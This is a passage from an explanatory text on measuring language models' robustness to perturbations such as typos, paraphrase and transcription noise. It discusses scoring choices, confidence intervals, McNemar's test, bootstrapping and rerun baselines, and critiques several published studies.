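| Essential information is missing | 0.92–0.95 |
| It cites fabricated evidence | 0.78–0.90 |
| It asks for a value that nobody can know yet | 0.36–0.74 |
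| It refers to something invented | 0.33–0.67 |
| It has an impossible premise | 0.07–0.08 for three models, 0.47 for the other |

Each model averaged between 0.55 and 0.73 over all five types, which obscures the near-total failure on impossible premises. Greater general ability did not prevent this failure. The strongest model, o4-mini, solved 98% of the original problems but almost never objected to an impossible premise, whereas the weakest, phi4-mini, solved 72% and had the rating of 0.47. All four models are now old, so the pattern is more informative than the numbers.

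Two features of the set-up could have affected the ratings. The prompt required a final numerical answer, which may have discouraged objections, though the models still flagged missing information. The judge, gpt-4o-mini, was also one of the four models tested and one of the three that hardly ever flagged an impossible premise, so it may have overlooked the same problem when rating the others. Golsefid recommends checking a sample of its ratings against human judgements.

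## Combining many perturbations and allowing for chance

Altering each sentence once shows how the system handles one typo or one paraphrase, but a different typo in the same sentence might have given a different result. In many studies, researchers therefore make several variants of each input. They then have to decide how to combine the results and estimate how much of the outcome could be due to chance.

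### Average, worst variant and any change

Suppose that a system sets the right alarm for "wake me at nine am" and for four of five variants of it. There are three common ways to score this input:

- The average over variants is 0.8, because four of the five outcomes stayed right.
- The worst-variant score is 0, because one outcome was wrong.
- The any-change rate counts the input as changed, along with every other input for which at least one variant gave a different outcome.

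If the original outcome was right, the worst variant is wrong exactly when at least one perturbation changed the outcome. This equivalence can fail if the original outcome was wrong, because a change may then correct the error or replace it with a different one.

The five cases still apply to each pair of original and variant. Each variant is CC or CI if the system got the original input right, and IC, ID or IS if it got it wrong. R1 becomes the share of an input's variants that stay right, averaged over the inputs that the system originally got right.

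The any-change rate depends heavily on the number of variants. If each variant independently has a 10% chance of turning a right outcome into a wrong one, the chance that at least one of five does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With ten variants it is 65%, and with twenty it is 88%, even though the system is no worse. In their tests of code generation, Wang and colleagues counted a failure if the system failed on any of five random versions, so their figures are not comparable with those from a single version.

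Independence is rarely realistic, because some sentences are more fragile than others. Suppose that a system originally gets 100 inputs right, that each input has five variants, and that 50 of the 500 variants cause a harmful change:

| How the 50 harmful changes fall | Average break rate | Inputs with any change |
|---|---|---|
| one each on 50 inputs | 10% | 50% |
| independently | 10% | about 41% |
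| all five variants of 10 inputs | 10% | 10% |

A developer would treat these systems differently because the last one has ten weak spots to repair, while the first can fail on half of its inputs, depending on how they are worded. Reporting both the average and the any-change rate distinguishes these cases.

The average across variants better estimates how many requests will fail in everyday use, provided that the variants resemble what users type. The result on the worst variant is more suitable when a single failure would be serious, or when someone may keep rewording a request until it fails.

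When inputs have different numbers of variants, the overall change rate depends on whether all pairs are pooled or rates are first averaged within each input. If the output changes for all ten variants of one input and for neither of the two variants of another, pooling the twelve pairs gives a change rate of 83%, but averaging within each input first gives 50%. Pooling gives more weight to inputs that are easy to vary, because they have more variants.

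### A worked use on translated programs

COBOL is an old programming language that still runs many banking and government systems. Ackerman, Ibraheem and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating perturbation robustness of generative systems that use COBOL code inputs*, tested a system that uses a language model to translate COBOL into Java. They aimed for nine variants of each of 22 code blocks, seven with changes to layout or syntax and two with renamed variables. The variants do the same thing as the original code.

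Two translations of the same program rarely match word for word, so the researchers compared the results of twelve yes-or-no checks instead. The checks include whether the Java code compiles, whether it reads and writes the same variables as the COBOL, and whether a language model acting as judge rates it at least 5 out of 7. A variant counts as changed if any of the twelve results differs from the result for the original. They then average within each input and across inputs:

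change rate = average over inputs of (changed variants / all variants of that input)

The rate was about 29%. The outcome is in effect a list of twelve results, and the study discards variants whose text is identical to the original, so the rate equals 1 − R123, averaged by input. R123 is therefore about 0.71.

This measure averages over variants but applies an "any" rule to the checks, so adding a thirteenth check could raise the rate but never lower it. The rates of two systems are therefore comparable only if both are tested with the same checks.

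The paper prints results for seven of the code blocks. In each block, between one and three of the nine variants changed, an average of 25%. Since every block had at least one changed variant, the any-change rate for the same data would be 100%.

In each of these seven blocks, the judge's verdict changed exactly as often as the combined measure did, so every changed variant must have had a changed verdict. Some of those changes may come from the judge, since a translation that deserves a score near 5 could pass one time and fail the next.

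Renaming variables had the largest effect, especially when the new names were meaningless. Among the other alterations, changes to spacing, line breaks and letter case mattered most. Ackerman and colleagues suggest standardising case and spacing before translation. Some alterations improved the output. For example, moving the full stop at the end of a sentence onto a new line often produced Java that could be parsed when the original translation could not.

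The 29% rate depends on the study's mix of alterations, which reflects how often each one can be applied to the code, not how often programmers write that way. A company that knows its programmers' habits could compute the rate for each kind of alteration and weight the rates accordingly.

### Results by kind of perturbation

An average over many kinds of perturbation can conceal large differences between them. Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, tested 17 kinds, from misspellings to dialect, with about 100 examples of each kind per task. GPT-4o wrote the altered texts, and people checked them and corrected the expected answers where necessary. Their score is the share of examples whose correctness changed in either direction:

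U = (CI + IC) / N

These are average values of U, in percent, for four of their six tasks. The first two columns average eight models and the others five:

| Perturbation | Finding names | Resolving pronouns | School mathematics | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 5.0 | 5.5 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| Capitalisation | 11.5 | 7.6 | 2.2 | 9.1 |
| Active to passive voice | 7.7 | 26.2 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
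| Names and items from other regions | 25.8 | 8.2 | 4.0 | 10.8 |
| Singlish (Singaporean English) | 8.5 | 15.8 | 3.0 | 12.8 |
| Negation | 7.4 | 24.4 | 12.8 | 23.2 |

The same alteration can be harmless in one task and disruptive in another. Rewriting a sentence in the passive changes the positions of the people "he" or "she" could refer to, which matters when the task is to decide whom the pronoun means but hardly affects arithmetic. Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that fluent rewording generally causes more changes in output than corrupted spelling or punctuation, although capitalisation is an important clue when the task is to find names.

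A high U doesn't always mean that performance got worse. When the researchers replaced names with ones from regions that are probably rare in training data, most of the resulting changes in the name-finding task were improvements. This perturbation has the highest instability in its column as measured by U, but the accuracy difference would have shown a gain.

The overall average also depends on which perturbations are included. For pronouns, it is 11.1% over all 17 kinds, but would be 8.4% without negation, passive voice and swapped grammatical roles.

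Results for individual models are much less certain than the averages. With 100 examples, a U of 5% has a margin of error of about ±4 points at the 95% confidence level. On misspelled pronoun questions, Claude 3.5 scored 2.0% and GPT-5 scored 7.1%, a difference of about five examples.

### Typos and 41 open-weight models

Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, gave 41 models of up to 9 billion parameters the list of 60 intents from MASSIVE and asked them to label 500 test utterances. They then repeated the test with typos, in lower case, without punctuation, and with neighbouring words swapped. They focused on the 28 models with clean accuracy above 30%.

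Typos did the most harm, and the losses varied widely. The last column subtracts the loss from the clean accuracy:

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Loss under typos (points) | Accuracy with typos (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 71.8 | 11.7 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64.2 | 6.9 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.4 | 1.3 | 61.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.8 | 25.9 | 25.9 |

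Ganesh and colleagues conclude that clean accuracy does not predict robustness to typos. The most accurate model on clean text lost nine times as many points as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, enough to erase its lead. This fits the earlier evidence that accuracy is a poor guide to robustness when people choose between models for the same task.

The exact losses are less certain because the researchers, as they acknowledge, generated only one random set of typos. A second set would misspell different letters. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had the smallest loss among many models, and the best of many noisy results tends to look worse when the test is repeated. Its loss of 1.3 points on 500 utterances is a net change of only six or seven answers. The gap of more than ten points between the two Qwen models is harder to attribute to chance.

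Word swaps reduced performance by 2.2 points on average. Lower-casing made a difference of exactly 0.0 points for all 28 models, probably because the utterances were already in lower case. If so, the test doesn't measure how the models handle capital letters, and none of its samples would enter the six scores, which cover only texts that changed. A tester can catch this problem by counting the altered texts before running the system.

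### Scoring by severity

A single score for typos also doesn't show how quickly a system gets worse as typos accumulate. Golsefid defined five increasing levels of each kind of perturbation, tested four models on 4,473 variants of 100 school mathematics problems, and summarised the results with three measures.

**Accuracy** at a level is the share of right answers there. **Stability** is also a share of right answers, but it gives more weight to texts that changed more:

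Stability = Σ (correctness × magnitude) / Σ magnitude

Correctness is 1 or 0 for ordinary problems. Magnitude is 1 − 2M/T, where M is the number of matching characters in the original and perturbed texts and T is their combined length. If a model is right on a text with a magnitude of 0.1 and wrong on one with a magnitude of 0.5, its accuracy is 0.5 but its Stability is 0.1/0.6, or 0.17.

**Collapse Point** is the lowest level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's accuracy on the original problems.

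Here are the Stability values, with the Collapse Point in brackets where there was one:

| | o4-mini | gemini-2.5-flash | gpt-4o-mini | phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on originals | 0.980 | 0.943 | 0.893 | 0.723 |
| Paraphrase | 0.965 | 0.917 | 0.867 | 0.685 |
| Spelling and other noise | 0.989 | 0.935 | 0.853 | 0.472 (level 2) |
| Formatting | 0.985 | 0.946 | 0.812 | 0.732 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 0.966 | 0.947 | 0.683 (level 1) | 0.729 |
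| Added background | 0.990 | 0.934 | 0.648 (level 3) | 0.776 |
| Conflicting instructions | 0.871 (level 5) | 0.740 (level 5) | 0.692 (level 2) | 0.561 (level 4) |

The models' Collapse Points differed by type of perturbation, which an overall average would hide. The small model phi4-mini was robust to irrelevant sentences but not to noisy spelling, and gpt-4o-mini showed the opposite pattern. All four models collapsed under conflicting instructions.

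Averaged over all kinds of perturbation, accuracy fell from 0.98 on the originals to 0.65 at level 5 for o4-mini, and from 0.72 to 0.41 for phi4-mini. Much of this fall comes from the Knowledge Boundary questions. Their five levels are the five kinds of unanswerable question, not increasing strengths of perturbation, and level 5 is the impossible premise. Combining these questions with graded typos makes accuracy appear to drop suddenly as perturbation gets stronger.

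The name "Stability" is misleading, because a model that never changes an answer scores only as high as its accuracy. On reformatted problems, phi4-mini scored 0.732 and o4-mini scored 0.985. Both scores were slightly higher than the models' accuracy on the original problems, so there is no sign that reformatting harmed either model.

The magnitude weights can be misleading too. Putting "wake me at nine am" in capitals gives a magnitude of 0.78, since only the spaces still match. Replacing "nine" with "five" changes the alarm time but gives a magnitude of only 0.11, so the harmless change would count seven times as much.

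A Collapse Point can also arise by chance. If the tests were spread evenly over the levels, each level of each answer-preserving kind would have between 115 and 165 tests, giving a margin of error of roughly 7 to 8 percentage points at an accuracy of 0.7. With five levels, a model whose true accuracy is just above the threshold has five chances to score below it.

### Tolerance to transcription noise

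For speech, word error rate is a natural measure of how severe a perturbation is. In *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*, Shapira and colleagues made synthetic recordings of conversations, added echo and increasing office noise, and transcribed them with Whisper. This gave seven versions of each conversation, with average word error rates from 0 to about 0.9. They tested four language models on summarising, answering questions and labelling dialogue acts.

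Their noise-toleration point is the lowest word error rate at which the score is clearly worse than on perfect transcripts. To find it, they draw a 95% interval around each score and find where the top of the interval for noisy transcripts meets the bottom of the interval for perfect ones. For summaries, this point was a word error rate between 0.07 and 0.3.

This measure depends on the size of the test set. Suppose a score starts at 0.80 and falls by 0.05 for every 0.1 of word error rate. If every interval extends 0.05 either way, they separate at a word error rate of 0.20. With four times as many conversations, the intervals are half as wide and separate at 0.10, so the same model would seem half as tolerant. Shapira and colleagues recognise a related problem with the dialogue labels, where models that did the task badly had high toleration points because their intervals were wide and their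 curves were flat.

Waiting for two intervals to separate is also stricter than an ordinary significance test. With equal and independent standard errors, separation requires a difference of 3.9 standard errors, while a test at the 5% level requires 2.8. The method therefore tends to overstate tolerance. A tester who wants to know how much noise users will accept could choose a loss in advance, such as three points, and find the word error rate that causes it.

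The other summary is the area under the curve of score against word error rate. It rewards models that do well across the whole range, but two curves can cross and still have the same area under them. On questions, GPT-4o-mini was better than Llama-3.1-8B with few transcription errors and worse with many. The area can't show that a company with good microphones and one with noisy call recordings should choose different models. Weighting each noise level by how often it occurs in practice would help.

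The curves for summaries do not show which model summarizes better. A judge model compared the seven summaries that one model had written from versions of the same meeting and divided 42 points among them, so every model's scores average 6, however good or bad its summaries are. A steeper curve means only that noise made more difference to the ranking of that model's own summaries. The scores therefore do not support the paper's claim that GPT-4o-mini outperforms the other models at low noise and falls behind at high noise.

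Word error rate isn't a complete measure of severity either. When the researchers corrected only the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the worst transcripts, the rate fell from about 0.9 to 0.4. GPT-4o-mini summarized the corrected transcripts much better than ordinary transcripts with a rate of 0.4. When the models answered questions, correcting names gave all four the largest gain relative to the amount of correction.

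### Plotting the five cases at each level

These severity measures all start from how good the output is at each level, so they can't show how many outcomes changed on the way. A tester can show this by plotting all five cases at every level. An invented system with 100 inputs might give these counts:

| Level | CC | CI | IC | ID | IS | Accuracy | R1 | R123 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
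| 0 (original) | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 76 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 14 | 79% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 70 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 76% | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 58 | 22 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 64% | 0.73 | 0.62 |

At level 1, accuracy has fallen by one point, but ten outcomes have changed. By level 2, 12 of the 20 original errors have disappeared or turned into different errors. A reader who saw only the accuracy curve would think the problems start at level 3.

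A stacked chart shows the counts as five bands. CC and CI always add up to 80, the number of originally right inputs, so a horizontal line at 80 separates them from IC, ID and IS. The CI band below the line widens as more right outputs become wrong, and the shrinking IS band above it shows how quickly the original wrong outputs change.

The inputs must be the same at every severity level. If easy sentences drop out at the higher levels, the curve reflects both the increase in severity and the change in sentences. Golsefid's procedure filters the variants and sorts them by measured magnitude, so different levels can contain different problems. Comparing only the problems that appear at every level would remove this difference.

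### The standard error of a score

A different sample of test sentences would have given a slightly different score. For a score that is a simple proportion p of n independent samples, the usual approximate 95% interval, which Ganesh and colleagues use for accuracy, is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For the FastSpeech intents, R1 is 0.828. The sample size n is 1,025, the number of altered texts whose original versions the classifier got right, not the 2,974 utterances in the test set. The standard error is 0.012 and the margin is ±0.023, so the interval runs from 0.805 to 0.851. Halving the margin would take four times as many samples.

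The interval covers only variation from the choice of sentences, not from a change of voice or recogniser. R123 also has a margin of ±0.023, but switching from FastSpeech to Tacotron raised it by 0.043 with the same test set and classifier.

The formula is unreliable when a score is close to 0 or 1. If all 20 outcomes that were right before perturbation stay right after it, the formula gives a margin of zero. But a system that gets 10% of such outcomes wrong after perturbation would still get all 20 right about 12% of the time, so a perfect score on a small test is weak evidence of robustness.

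### McNemar's test

McNemar's test checks whether a fall in accuracy could be due to chance:

(CI − IC)² / (CI + IC)

If the perturbation had no net effect, each switch between right and wrong would be equally likely to go either way. The difference between CI and IC would then typically be around √(CI + IC). For the FastSpeech intents, the difference is 176 − 16 = 160 and the square root of 192 is about 14, so the difference is more than eleven times what chance would typically produce. Squaring this ratio gives the test statistic, 133, and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level.

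When there are few switches, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability directly. With five harmful switches and one helpful one, a split at least that uneven occurs 22% of the time by chance.

Like the accuracy difference, McNemar's test detects only net change and ignores changed errors. A system with 90 harmful changes and 90 improvements gets a test statistic of zero, the same as one with a single change in each direction. A nonsignificant result means that the test found no clear change in accuracy, but the outcomes may still be very unstable.

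The test can also compare two models on the same inputs, with one model's answers as "before" and the other's as "after". Ganesh and colleagues compared the five most accurate models on MASSIVE this way, using 500 utterances with no typos added. None of the ten pairs differed significantly (p-values between 0.14 and 0.34), so the sample was too small to establish which model was best.

Testing many combinations of perturbation and model produces false alarms. Seventeen kinds of perturbation and eight models make 136 tests. If none of the perturbations had any effect, about seven tests would still be significant at the 5% level. A tester should either use a stricter threshold or treat isolated significant results as tentative until they are checked on new data.

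### Bootstrapping by original input

The formulas above assume that the samples are independent, but variants of the same sentence are not. If the system has low confidence in its output for one request for an alarm, several variants of that request are likely to fail together. In the extreme case, where all ten variants of each input behave alike, 1,000 pairs from 100 inputs contain no more information than 100 pairs. The true standard error is then more than three times the formula's value for 1,000 pairs.

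Bootstrapping can account for this. It estimates how much a score would vary between test sets by drawing new ones from the data at hand:

1. Draw as many original inputs as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Include all the variants of each drawn input.
3. Calculate the score.
4. Repeat this several thousand times.
5. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

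Drawing whole inputs preserves the tendency of an input's variants to fail together. The method works for all six scores, including those whose denominators depend on the results. To compare two systems, the tester calculates both systems' scores on each drawn test set and looks at the range of the differences.

In their 2024 study, which proposed using Cohen's h, Ackerman and colleagues resampled by group and marked results whose intervals exclude zero. The mark tells us little about the absolute value of h, because an average of absolute changes can't be negative. An interval above zero shows only that some answers changed.

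A bootstrap should draw the largest unit that the samples share. Golsefid's 4,473 tests come from 100 problems, so the unit should be the problem. This grouping also affects the margin for accuracy on the originals, because each model answered the 100 problems three times. For phi4-mini, treating the 300 answers as independent gives a margin of ±5 points, but if its three answers to each problem always agreed, the margin would be ±9. In the COBOL study, the 22 blocks of code come from nine programs, and blocks from the same program may share a style. Drawing programs would be safer, although nine is too few for a reliable interval.

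### A baseline from rerunning the same input

Everything so far assumes that the system always gives the same output for the same text. This is true of the classifiers that Kubis and colleagues tested, but many language models choose their words partly at random, so their answers can change even when the input stays the same.

Suppose that a system always answers half of the test inputs correctly and answers each of the other half correctly 80% of the time. The tester runs every input twice without altering it:

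- The first answer is right with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90.
- Both answers are right with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.82.
- R1 is therefore 0.82/0.90 = 0.91.

A reader who mistook this for a perturbation test would conclude that the perturbation had made 9% of the right answers wrong. The expected accuracy difference is zero, because 8% of all answers change from right to wrong and another 8% change from wrong to right. McNemar's test would usually show no significant difference. R1 drops because it is computed only on inputs that were answered correctly the first time, and some of those answers were right by chance.

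The any-change rate overstates how sensitive a system is to perturbation because it also counts random changes. If this system were rerun five times on unchanged inputs, it would fail at least once on 30% of those it first got right. If five real variants produced a similar rate, some or all of it could be random variation.

To measure this variation, the tester reruns the original inputs under the same settings and calculates the same scores. If R1 is 0.91 for reruns and 0.85 for misspelled inputs, typos account for about 6 of the 15 points lost. When the score is an any-change rate, the number of reruns should match the number of variants. Resampling the original inputs with a bootstrap can then show whether the two scores differ by more than chance would explain.

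Zhang and colleagues repeated every question both with and without irrelevant text, so they could separate the text's effect from random variation. Golsefid posed each original problem three times but published only the average, which doesn't show how often the three answers disagreed. One of the models, o4-mini, ran with its default settings because it offers no control over randomness.

Setting a model's "temperature" to zero turns off random sampling, which reduces the variation but doesn't always remove it. Small rounding differences in the hardware can still change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely. One extra run is enough to find out whether this matters for a given system.

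Another option is to run each input several times and use the most common answer as the outcome. In the example above, taking a majority of five answers would raise R1 for reruns from 0.91 to 0.97. This makes a perturbation's effect easier to see, but it measures a more reliable system than the one users get if the product runs the model only once.

A rerun should repeat every random step that follows the input, including the evaluation. In the COBOL study, this would mean translating the unaltered code again and having the judge evaluate the new translation. If the verdict changed for 10% of unaltered blocks, randomness alone could explain about a third of the 29% change rate.

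In the *FLUKE* results for the name-finding task, DeepSeek R1 had a U of at least 8.2% for all 17 kinds of perturbation, including minor changes to a single word, while Llama 3.1 was below 5% for ten of them. Otmakhova and colleagues interpret this as a sign that R1, a reasoning model, is more fragile. It may be, but a model whose answers vary between runs would also have a similar minimum U across all kinds of perturbation. Running R1 twice on the original sentences would distinguish the two explanations.
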